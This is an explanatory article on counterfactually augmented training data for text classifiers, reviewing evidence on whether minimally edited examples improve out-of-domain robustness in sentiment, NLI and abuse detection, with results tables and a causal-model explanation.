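# Does training on counterfactually augmented data improve out-of-distribution robustness?

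## What counterfactually augmented data is and what is claimed for it

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for text classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a text. People make it by editing labeled examples just enough that a different label becomes correct. The training set includes both the original, called the seed example, and the edited version. The data is called counterfactual because the edited text stands in for what the writer would have written if they had held the opposite opinion. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) proposed the method to stop classifiers from relying on words that merely happen to occur with a label. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether it does this any better than collecting more ordinary text.

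### Shortcuts

A classifier learns which properties of a text go with which label, but it isn't trained to separate the properties that make a label correct from those that only tend to occur with it. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a simple word-weighting classifier on film reviews from the website IMDb, "horror" was one of the strongest signs of a bad review and "romantic" was a sign of a good one. Both words name genres. Many horror films get very good reviews, and the word "horror" doesn't help a classifier judge reviews of products such as toasters.

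Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcuts" for such rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In a toy demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

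In text, a shortcut (often called a "spurious feature" in the literature) is a property that predicts the label in the training source but may not do so elsewhere. A robust feature is a property whose relation to the label stays the same across sources. For example, "awful" signals a low opinion of a film, a toaster or a hotel. Joshi and He (2021) use this statistical definition in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Kaushik and colleagues instead define spurious features causally, as those that can be changed without changing the correct label. Replacing "horror" with "comedy" in a hostile review, for instance, leaves the review hostile. The two definitions mostly pick out the same words, but they can differ. An irrelevant word could in principle keep its association with the label everywhere, in which case relying on it would not reduce accuracy.

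Researchers usually test a classifier on a random held-out part of the data they collected, which does not expose shortcuts because that part has the same quirks as the rest. This is an in-domain test set, since its examples come from the training source. An out-of-domain test set holds examples of the same task from a different source, such as Amazon reviews or tweets for a classifier trained on IMDb reviews. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 IMDb reviews, and it got 87.8% right on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since a new source also brings unfamiliar vocabulary.

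Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 misleading associations and found that even the best often relied on them.

The other relevant task is natural language inference (NLI), which involves deciding whether a premise sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second sentence, the hypothesis. The standard training set is SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked for three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For example, given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding a "not" or a "nobody" is a quick way to contradict a premise,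 so hurried workers made a habit of it, and negation words became a sign of contradiction.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how accurate such habits could make a classifier. They trained one on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, against 34% for always guessing the most common label, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Three strong NLI models scored 92 to 93% on the test pairs this classifier got right and 69 to 73% on the pairs it got wrong.

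### How the editors worked

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. Each editor received a text, its current label and a target label, and was told to revise the text to fit the target label, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. The last instruction matters most, because without it an editor could write a fresh review, and comparing the two texts would no longer show which words determined the label.

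For sentiment, the researchers dropped the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and sampled 2,500 of the remainder, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review. Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the others, the researchers picked one revision at random, which gave 2,440 pairs. The training set has 1,707 of these pairs, or 3,414 reviews.

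In one seed review, the reviewer describes "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gives 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, and left "sports movie" alone. Others reversed reviews more subtly. One inserted "supposed to be" before "fantastic" in a sentence about the world of Atlantis, and another put scare quotes around a reviewer's praise. Kaushik and colleagues found that when two people edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. Any single edit therefore shows only one of several ways to reverse a review.

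The NLI data took more steps to build because the task has three labels and two sentences to edit. The researchers sampled 1,750 seed pairs from SNLI's training set. In one task, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two labels the pair did not have. In another, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise in the same way, giving four edits per seed. Three other workers judged each edited pair, and the researchers decided any case where the three disagreed. They kept a seed only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), a later study using the same data, reports a final training set of 1,666 seeds and 6,664 edited pairs, or about 8,300 pairs in total.

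One seed pairs the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" with the hypothesis "The man has no glasses", which contradicts it. The hypothesis was edited to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails, and to "The man wears bifocals", which may or may not be true. In a premise edit for another seed, with the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", an editor changed "elderly woman" in the premise to "elderly person", which changed the label from entailment to neutral.

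Researchers also use minimal edits purely for testing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small label-changing edits to existing test examples to see whether a model's prediction changes with the label. Sceptics about training on such edits still accept their use for testing.

### Why "horror" stops predicting the label

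Suppose that 100 of the seed reviews contain the word "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. An editor who turns a negative horror review into a positive one has no reason to remove "horror". Editing therefore adds 70 positive and 30 negative reviews that contain the word. The combined set has 100 of each, so the word carries no information about the label. The same happens with any starting split and any word that editors leave alone, so nobody has to list the shortcuts beforehand.

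Training on the edited reviews alone would be no better than training on the seeds. In the edited reviews "horror" leans the other way, 70 positive to 30 negative, so a classifier would learn the reverse shortcut. Combining the two sets cancels this association, while words that editors do change, such as "worst" and "amazing", stay tied to their labels. Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror" and "romantic" no longer predicted sentiment in their word-weighting classifier after it was trained on the combined set. They expected this classifier to work better on other kinds of text, since genre words mean little in a review of a kitchen appliance, while "excellent" and "awful" still indicate sentiment.

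In NLI, the premise edits serve the same purpose. They change the label but leave the hypothesis as it was, so each hypothesis appears under all three labels, and a classifier that reads only hypotheses is trained on conflicting labels for the same input.

But the cancelling works only for features that editors leave unchanged, and editors often add negation. Kaushik and colleagues found that "no" was among the words editors inserted most often when turning hypotheses into contradictions. Hypothesis edits can therefore strengthen the shortcut from negation to contradiction that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI.

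### Three different claims

The claim that CAD "helps" can mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The weakest claim, tested by the add-on comparison, is that training on seeds plus edits beats training on the seeds alone. On the NLI data, this compares about 8,300 training pairs with 1,666. More training data usually helps, so a gain does not show that edits are better than other extra data. Work from 2026, mostly with machine-written edits, still relies on this comparison. *iFlip* (2026) uses a baseline trained only on the original data. So does *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), where adding edits raised ordinary test accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% and accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. Even this claim does not always hold. In *Macro* (2026), adding edits from one rival generation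 method lowered accuracy on both datasets tested.

A stronger claim is that adding edits helps more than adding the same number of unedited examples from the source of the seeds. Only an equal-size comparison tests this. For sentiment, that means comparing training on 1,707 seeds and their 1,707 edits with training on about 3,400 unedited IMDb reviews. For NLI, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares training on the edited set with training on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, drawn to match its size, and with training on the seeds alone.

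The last claim concerns money. Changing a few words may be quicker than writing something new, in which case a fixed budget buys more edited examples than fresh ones. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, put this in terms of a cost ratio *r*, the price of one edited example divided by the price of one newly written example. If each seed and its edits form a cluster of *c* examples, and a new example costs one unit, then *C* clusters cost

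*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*.

With a budget of 1,500 units and clusters of four, each cluster costs 2.5 units at *r* = 0.5, so the budget pays for 600 clusters, or 2,400 examples, compared with 1,500 from the ordinary method. At *r* = 1 the edits save nothing, both methods yield 1,500 examples, and the cost comparison becomes the equal-size comparison. At *r* = 0 the edits are free, and it becomes the add-on comparison. The price of an edit therefore determines which of those two comparisons is closer to a buyer's real situation. Khashabi and colleagues edited yes/no questions and encouraged workers to change the answer but, unlike Kaushik, also kept edits that left it the same.

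### The models and the dispute

Most of the experiments fine-tune one of two language models, BERT or RoBERTa. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, adding an output layer for the task, and continuing to train the whole model on labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model built at Google and trained mainly to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook, trained essentially the same model for longer on more text, over 160GB compared with 16GB.

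With these models and some simpler ones, the studies reached conflicting results. Kaushik and colleagues found that sentiment classifiers trained on CAD nearly always did better on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets than classifiers trained on the same number of ordinary reviews. Khashabi and colleagues, working on question answering, recommended edits if each costs less than about 60% as much as a new question. Huang and colleagues then found that CAD did no better than the same number of ordinary pairs in language inference, and did worse on test examples built around negation. Joshi and He call the results mixed, which they attribute to editors changing too few of the features that matter. There are reasonable arguments for and against CAD. A seed and its edit differ in only a few words, so together they show what decides the label far more precisely than two unrelated examples could.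 But the edit also repeats nearly everything in its seed, while a fresh example would add new words, situations and reasons for an answer to be right or wrong.

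## The evidence that it helps: sentiment and abuse classifiers

The best results for CAD come from sentiment classification, in comparisons that used equal amounts of training data, so extra data can't explain them. In 2019 Kaushik and colleagues trained each of five classifiers twice, once on CAD and once on the same number of ordinary IMDb reviews, about 3,400. They tested both versions on text that has little to do with films: Amazon reviews from six categories (beauty, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software), Yelp reviews, and tweets from a 2017 research competition.

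Two of the classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and Naive Bayes, use only the words in a review and how often each appears. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads a text in order, forwards and backwards, and it was trained only on the 3,400 reviews. The ELMo classifier puts a similar network on top of word representations that a larger model had already learned from other text. The fifth classifier was BERT.

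### Amazon, Yelp and Twitter

Classifiers trained on CAD were more accurate than those trained on ordinary reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 85.1% with CAD and 80.0% without, and Naive Bayes scored 82.6% with CAD and 66.9% without. The exception was ELMo on Amazon, which scored 78.4% with CAD and 79.1% without. The average gain over all 15 comparisons was about 7 points. BERT's average gain was about 4 points, and its error rate on Yelp fell from 14.7% to 10.6%.

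A year later, Kaushik and colleagues published a second set of results from the same three sources. The 2019 test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but the new ones had equal numbers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on CAD and after training on the same number of ordinary reviews.

| Test set | Classifier | 2019: CAD / ordinary | Gain | 2020, balanced: CAD / ordinary | Gain |
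|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | SVM | 77.1 / 74.7 | +2.4 | 79.3 / 74.5 | +4.8 |
| Amazon | Naive Bayes | 82.6 / 66.9 | +15.7 | 78.6 / 74.3 | +4.3 |
| Amazon | Bi-LSTM | 82.7 / 65.9 | +16.8 | 71.4 / 68.9 | +2.5 |
| Amazon | ELMo | 78.4 / 79.1 | −0.7 | not tested | |
| Amazon | BERT | 85.1 / 80.0 | +5.1 | 83.3 / 80.0 | +3.3 |
| Twitter | SVM | 66.5 / 61.2 | +5.3 | 66.8 / 63.1 | +3.7 |
| Twitter | Naive Bayes | 73.9 / 64.6 | +9.3 | 72.4 / 63.7 | +8.7 |
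| Twitter | Bi-LSTM | 68.7 / 55.3 | +13.4 | 58.2 / 50.7 | +7.5 |
| Twitter | ELMo | 70.0 / 69.5 | +0.5 | not tested | |
| Twitter | BERT | 82.9 / 79.3 | +3.6 | 82.8 / 72.6 | +10.2 |
| Yelp | SVM | 87.6 / 81.8 | +5.8 | 85.6 / 81.9 | +3.7 |
| Yelp | Naive Bayes | 89.6 / 77.5 | +12.1 | 86.3 / 82.3 | +4.0 |
| Yelp | Bi-LSTM | 86.2 / 78.0 | +8.2 | 73.7 / 72.0 | +1.7 |
| Yelp | ELMo | 87.2 / 82.0 | +5.2 | not tested | |
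| Yelp | BERT | 89.4 / 85.3 | +4.1 | 86.6 / 84.3 | +2.3 |

Some of the gains changed a great deal between the two papers. Naive Bayes's gain on Amazon shrank from 15.7 points to 4.3, while BERT's gain on Twitter grew from 3.6 to 10.2. Both papers list the same in-domain accuracies for the SVM, Naive Bayes and BERT, down to the decimal, so these classifiers were most likely not retrained and only the test sets changed. The Bi-LSTM, however, had a new design in the 2020 paper.

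The mix of labels in a test set can make two equally good classifiers look very different. Suppose one classifier gets 90% of positive reviews right but only 60% of negative ones, and another does the reverse. On a balanced test set, both score 75%. If 80% of the reviews are positive, the first scores 84% and the second 66%. Something like this seems to have happened with Naive Bayes on Amazon. Balancing the labels raised the ordinary version's accuracy from 66.9% to 74.3% and lowered the CAD version's from 82.6% to 78.6%, so much of the original gap came from which label each version favored.

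CAD still did better in all 12 balanced comparisons, which is good evidence that the gain is real in these experiments. Its size is less certain, since the average gain for the three classifiers that appear unchanged in both papers fell from 7 points to 5. About 5 points is a fairer summary than the 15.7 points for Naive Bayes, and BERT gained only 2 or 3 points on the two review sites.

### Variation between training runs

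Two neural networks trained on the same data can differ by several points because of chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Neither paper reports repeated runs for these tables. The 2020 paper averages over five runs only in separate experiments that replace words with random ones. It also gives two in-domain accuracies for an SVM trained on the 1,707 seed reviews, 87.8% in the main text and 80.0% in an appendix. The 2019 paper lists 87.8% for an SVM trained on 19,000 reviews, so one of the figures may be an error.

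*PairCFR* repeated the equal-size comparison with ten training runs per model and added SST-2, a test set of sentences from film reviews. Over the four out-of-domain test sets, BERT averaged 85.4% after training on ordinary reviews and 86.3% after training on CAD. RoBERTa averaged 87.1% and 87.7%. These gains of 0.9 and 0.6 points are much smaller than the earlier ones.

The results also differed between the test sets that make up the averages. With CAD, BERT gained 3.2 points on SST-2 and 1.6 on tweets, stayed level on Amazon, and lost 1.1 on Yelp. RoBERTa also lost points on Yelp. The CAD results on tweets had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs, so a single run could easily have shown a gain of 4 points or a loss of 1.

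The gap between CAD and ordinary data narrowed mainly because the baseline got better. BERT trained on CAD scored about the same in both studies, going from 85.1% in 2019 to 86.4% in *PairCFR* on Amazon and from 89.4% to 89.9% on Yelp. BERT trained on ordinary reviews improved much more, from 80.0% to 86.4% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 91.0% on Yelp. The comparison is rough, since the two studies may have used different test reviews or different ordinary reviews for training, but it suggests that a weak baseline accounts for part of the 2019 gain.

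Two other studies found gains for sentiment. In one, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), CAD generally beat the same amount of ordinary data on SST-2, Amazon and Yelp, and the one exception was in language inference. The paper's proposed explanation is that only a few features decide sentiment, so editors end up changing most of them.

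*CORE* (2022) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later model in the BERT family, on the full IMDb training set, then added either the 1,707 human edits or the same number of ordinary Amazon film reviews. The edits raised accuracy from 75.3% to 75.8% on tweets, from 84.6% to 88.2% on SST-2 and from 90.0% to 91.3% on Yelp. Results varied by less than half a point between runs. The edits made the training set only 7% larger, so the extra data alone can hardly explain the gain on SST-2.

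Adding ordinary reviews lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 84.6% to 73.2%, which makes the edits look 15 points better than ordinary data. But it is odd that a few more film reviews would lower accuracy so much. The Amazon sample may have had an unusual mix of labels or styles, and it came from a different source than the seeds. The gain over the unaugmented training set, between 0.5 and 3.6 points, is the safer estimate of how much the edits help.

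### Reviews flipped by software

Paying people to edit reviews is expensive, so in 2020 Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether software could do it. They tried four style-transfer programs, published between 2017 and 2020, which rewrite a sentence to reverse its sentiment while trying to keep its content. Because the programs worked best on short passages, the team put each review through one sentence at a time, cut off long sentences after 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and joined the results into a new review. Adding these flipped reviews to the seeds again gave about 3,400 training examples.

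Training on human edits beat training on edits from any of the four programs, with every classifier on every balanced test set (48 comparisons). With BERT, the lead ranged from 4.9 to 21.5 points on Amazon and from 1.9 to 9.5 on Yelp. So the quality of the edit matters, and pairing each review with a version of the opposite label isn't enough by itself.

The paper also states that flipped reviews often worked better out-of-domain than the same amount of ordinary data, but its table doesn't support "often". Flipped reviews did better in 8 of the 48 comparisons, and four of those were for the Bi-LSTM on tweets, where the model trained on ordinary reviews scored 50.7%, barely above chance.

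Part of the trouble was that some of the programs produced very bad reviews. BERT trained only on one program's output labeled 37.9% of ordinary IMDb reviews correctly, worse than guessing. A classifier can do that badly only if many of its training labels are wrong. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the tools available in 2020, but it can't show that good edits have to come from people.

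### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, tested CAD on sentiment, sexism and hate speech. In the sexism data, an editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". In the hate speech data, "my brother" replaced "immigrants" in a post that calls them the opposite of hard work.

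The researchers kept the training sets the same size by replacing some of the original examples with edits. Edits made up half of the training examples for sentiment and hate speech. They made up a quarter for sexism, because that data had edits in one direction only, from sexist to non-sexist. The researchers tested out-of-domain performance on tweets for sentiment, posts from a 2021 sexism detection competition for sexism, and tweets about immigrants and women for hate speech.

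The figures below are macro F1 scores rather than accuracy, each averaged over five runs. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of posts deserving a flag that get one). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a classifier can't score well by always choosing the more common label. This removes some of the problem that distorted the 2019 sentiment results.

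| Task | Classifier | In-domain: CAD / ordinary | Out-of-domain: CAD / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Sentiment | Logistic regression | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.58 |
| Sexism | BERT | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| Sexism | Logistic regression | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.49 |

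Logistic regression is another classifier that weights words. Training on CAD gave better out-of-domain scores in all six comparisons, each with p < 0.01 on a significance test that compares two classifiers on the same test examples. For BERT, the gain was large on sexism (0.10) but only 0.02 on sentiment and 0.03 on hate speech. Even the improved abuse classifiers did badly on new sources. A score of 0.66 is closer to the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing than to the 0.93 the hate speech classifier scored in-domain.

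The researchers also tested the classifiers on adversarial examples, which are texts that a program has altered without changing the correct label. The program replaced either words with synonyms or names with other names. Classifiers trained on ordinary data scored higher on these, as they did on the original in-domain texts. The researchers conclude that CAD neither helped nor hurt, because classifiers trained on it lost no more from the alterations than the others did. For BERT, this is true of name changes, and of synonyms in the sentiment and sexism data. But on hate speech, synonyms lowered BERT's score from 0.93 to 0.85 with CAD, and only from 0.98 to 0.96 with ordinary data. Logistic regression lost more from synonyms with CAD in all three tasks. On sentiment, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.75 with CAD and from 0.86 to 0.83 with ordinary data.

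They then asked which edits help most. They separated direct edits, which act on the thing the classifier should detect, from general edits, which use a device such as negation or hedging. Direct edits change emotional words for sentiment, gender words for sexism, and identity terms for hate speech. They sorted the edits using word lists, which were right for 89 of 100 sampled edits. Direct edits made up 98% of the sentiment edits and 79% of the sexism edits, but only 23% of the hate speech edits. Sentiment had too few general edits to compare the two kinds.

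For sexism, BERT did best out-of-domain when it trained on direct edits. For hate speech, an equal mix of direct and general edits worked better, and general edits alone gave mixed results. Edits made up only 10 to 20% of the training data, because there weren't enough of every type, so the results offer limited guidance on which edits to commission. They do suggest that the benefit may be smaller if all the editors make the same kind of change.

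### False alarms on harmless posts

Swapping "Females" for "AI" to make a sexist post harmless can also teach a classifier to treat gender words as signs of sexism, although most posts that mention women aren't sexist. Sen and colleagues examined the words that mattered most to their logistic regression classifiers. Those trained on ordinary data relied on words such as "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism, while those trained on CAD relied more on emotional words, gender words and slurs. Sen and colleagues count this as progress because they treat the words on their lists as the core of each concept. But a gender word is only a clue to sexism, and it can become a shortcut too.

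In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) measured the harm by the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags as abusive. They calculated it separately on out-of-domain posts that contain gender or identity words and on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 test cases that probe specific weaknesses of hate speech detectors.

CAD raised the false positive rate in seven of eight comparisons. On the sexism data, BERT trained with CAD flagged 37% of harmless posts, against 16% with ordinary training. It also missed fewer sexist posts, 33% against 64%, and its macro F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.65. But it was more than twice as likely to flag harmless posts that mention gender, and some of these posts describe abuse the writer has suffered. A platform that deletes flagged posts could therefore be worse off with CAD, despite the higher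 F1.

The exception was BERT trained to detect hate speech and tested on HateCheck, where CAD cut the false positive rate from 24% to 8%. The cases that only the CAD version got right included friendly sentences about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". The researchers point out that most hate speech edits changed emotional words, which would teach a classifier that an identity term can appear in a kind sentence. Training on direct edits alone gave high false positive rates on HateCheck for both tasks. For hate speech, a mix of edit types lowered the rate without lowering F1.

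### The cost in-domain

Supporters of CAD concede that it can lower accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. Kaushik and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "there may be a price to pay" for breaking shortcuts, though perhaps not a substantial one. In their own results, the losses were small and limited to two of the five classifiers. On the 488 original test reviews, BERT scored 88.5% when trained on CAD and 90.2% when trained on the same number of ordinary reviews, a difference of about eight reviews. The SVM lost 1.4 points. The other three classifiers did better with CAD, and Naive Bayes gained 3.7 points.

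Later studies found the in-domain loss more consistently. In *PairCFR*, which averaged over ten runs, CAD lowered accuracy on IMDb from 90.2% to 88.2% for BERT and from 92.7% to 90.1% for RoBERTa. Both losses are larger than the same models' average out-of-domain gains. In the 2021 experiments by Sen and colleagues, CAD lowered in-domain macro F1 in all six comparisons. On hate speech, BERT's score fell from 0.98 to 0.93 and logistic regression's fell from 0.92 to 0.72.

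Some loss is expected, because a shortcut such as "horror" does predict the label within IMDb, and a classifier that stops using it loses useful information there. Edited reviews also read a little differently from natural ones, so replacing ordinary reviews with edited ones makes the training set less like the test set.

Sen and colleagues varied the share of edited examples in the training data. As the share grew, their logistic regression classifiers did worse in-domain. Out-of-domain performance improved at first and then fell, possibly because the classifiers had begun to learn quirks of the edits. Overall, equal numbers of edited and original examples worked best.

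In these experiments the edits replaced ordinary examples. When Kaushik and colleagues instead added their 1,707 edits to 19,000 ordinary reviews, in-domain accuracy stayed at 93.2% for BERT and 87.8% for the SVM, and rose slightly for the other three classifiers. A team that already has plenty of ordinary data therefore risks little in-domain accuracy by adding edits. A team limited to a fixed number of examples has to choose between edits and ordinary examples, and the choice depends on whether the classifier will be used on data from its training source or from a different one.

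## The causal argument for why edits should help

A classifier that stops using genre words loses a little accuracy on IMDb and gains some on Amazon or Yelp. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues tried to explain this with a small model from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from associations. They used the model to work out when a classifier will rely on an irrelevant feature and why edits should prevent this, then tested one of its predictions on real text.

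### Two features and a hidden cause

The model replaces a review with a few numbers. Suppose *x*₁ is how much praise a review contains, *x*₂ is how much it talks about romance, and *y* is how positive it is. A hidden common cause, *z*, affects both features. It could be the film's budget, if expensive films tend to earn more praise and contain more romance. The label *y* depends only on *x*₁. Kaushik and colleagues give each link its own strength, but the arithmetic is easiest if every strength is 1:

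*x*₁ = *z* + *u*₁

*x*₂ = *z* + *u*₂

*y* = *x*₁ + *u*₃

Here *z* and the three *u* terms are independent random quantities with variance 1. The *u* terms stand for everything else that affects a feature or the label.

A linear regression predicts *y* as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with the weights that make the average squared error smallest. The weight on romance is

*w*₂ = (Var(*x*₁) × Cov(*x*₂, *y*) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) × Cov(*x*₁, *y*)) / (Var(*x*₁) × Var(*x*₂) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)²)

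where Var is variance and Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Both features have variance 2. The covariance is 1 between the two features, 2 between *x*₁ and *y*, and 1 between *x*₂ and *y*. So *w*₂ = (2 × 1 − 1 × 2) / (2 × 2 − 1) = 0, and the matching formula gives *w*₁ = 1. Romance does go with positive reviews in this data, but it gets no weight, because once you know *x*₁, *x*₂ tells you nothing more about *y*.

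That changes if the regression has only a noisy measurement of *x*₁. Noise of variance *s* raises the variance of the measured *x*₁ to 2 + *s* and leaves the covariances alone, which gives

*w*₁ = 3 / (3 + 2*s*) and *w*₂ = *s* / (3 + 2*s*).

Without noise the weights are 1 and 0. At *s* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at *s* = 3 they are equal. With noise, romance is useful because it helps predict *z*, which helps predict how much praise the review really contained.

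A network receives the words of a review without error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that training on a limited number of examples gives it only a rough representation of what the text means, which has the same effect as noise.

The model can also be used to calculate how relying on *x*₂ affects error, although Kaushik and colleagues don't do this. At *s* = 1, a regression that ignores *x*₂ has an average squared error of 1.67 in all the sources considered here. Using *x*₂ lowers the error to 1.60 in the training source. The same weights give an error of 1.76 in a new source where *x*₂ varies as much as before but is unrelated to *z*, and 1.92 in one where the relation between *z* and *x*₂ is reversed. Dropping the shortcut therefore raises error slightly in-domain and lowers it by more elsewhere, as in most of the sentiment results.

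### What an edit does to the weights

Suppose that someone sets *x*₁ by hand, without regard to *z*, which in causal inference is called an intervention. The praise in a review no longer depends on the film's budget, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent. Since *y* depends only on *x*₁, it is also independent of *x*₂. Both covariances in the numerator of *w*₂ are then zero, so *w*₂ is zero, however noisy the measurement of *x*₁. If the values set by hand vary as much as the old ones did, then *w*₁ = 2 / (2 + *s*), or 0.67 at *s* = 1, the same as in the regression that ignores romance.

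Editors choose a value of *x*₁ that fits the opposite label rather than setting it at random, so each value of *x*₂ appears once with each label in the combined seeds and edits, as in the "horror" example. Kaushik and colleagues claim only that this resembles an intervention "in a qualitative sense".

### When the label comes before the text

In the model so far, the text determines the label, which fits an annotator who reads a review and then labels it. But a reviewer usually has an opinion before writing, so Kaushik and colleagues give a second version in which the label causes the text. The hidden cause *z* now affects both the reviewer's opinion, *y*, and another attribute such as the film's genre. The opinion produces *x*₁ and the genre produces *x*₂.

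With every strength and variance again equal to 1, the weights are 5 / (8 + 3*s*) for *x*₁ and (1 + *s*) / (8 + 3*s*) for *x*₂. Even without measurement noise (*s* = 0), *x*₂ gets a weight of 0.125, because praise is an imperfect sign of the opinion behind it and genre still improves the prediction.

Here, an edit is instead an intervention on the label. The researchers ask for the opposite label, and the editor simulates the review that would have followed from it, with everything else the same. Because the researchers chose the new label, it doesn't depend on *z*, and the weight on *x*₂ again falls to zero.

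The advantage of edits over ordinary data depends on which of the two versions is true. If the text causes the label, the classifier gives the shortcut weight only because its representation is rough, and more ordinary examples should gradually fix that. If the label causes the text, the classifier will still give the shortcut some weight no matter how many ordinary examples it sees.

For reviews, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, favor the second version because the writer's sentiment comes before the text. Joshi and He make the same choice for both sentiment and NLI. This fits SNLI, where workers knew which label they were writing for. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) treats the direction as something to discover for each review, using a rule from psychology about how people sum up an experience. Veitch, D'Amour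 and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that when a classifier's predictions don't change with irrelevant parts of the text, its guarantees in a new source depend on the causal direction.

### Replacing words with random ones

In both versions, extra noise on *x*₁ shifts weight to the shortcut, *x*₂. Extra noise on *x*₂ shifts weight back to *x*₁, provided *x*₁ is an imperfect predictor. In the first version with *s* = 1, adding noise of variance 1 to *x*₂ changes the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.625 and 0.125.

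Kaushik and colleagues tested this. They treated the words that editors had changed as *x*₁ and all the other words as *x*₂. In the 1,707 seed reviews, they replaced between 0 and 100% of the words of one kind with random words from the vocabulary, trained a classifier on the result, and repeated this five times. If the theory is right, noise on the edited words should lower accuracy most out-of-domain. Noise on the other words should lower accuracy on IMDb, but lower out-of-domain accuracy less or even raise it.

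The table gives accuracy in percent when the researchers replaced none of the words, all of the edited words, or all of the others.

| Classifier | Test set | None replaced | Edited words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM | Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT | IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT | Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

Adding noise to the edited words lowered accuracy, as predicted. The SVM lost 11.1 points on IMDb and 28.4 on Yelp, where it ended up near chance, and BERT lost 18.4 and 31.4. This isn't strong support for the causal model, because editors mostly changed the words that express an opinion, and nearly any theory would predict that a classifier trained on reviews without those words would do worse.

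The prediction about the other words is a better test, because you wouldn't expect a classifier to improve after training on reviews that are mostly gibberish. The SVM improved by 1.5 points on Yelp, 3.7 on Amazon and 3.9 on tweets. A Bi-LSTM gained 4.2 points on Yelp and 3.0 on Amazon but lost 1.3 on tweets.

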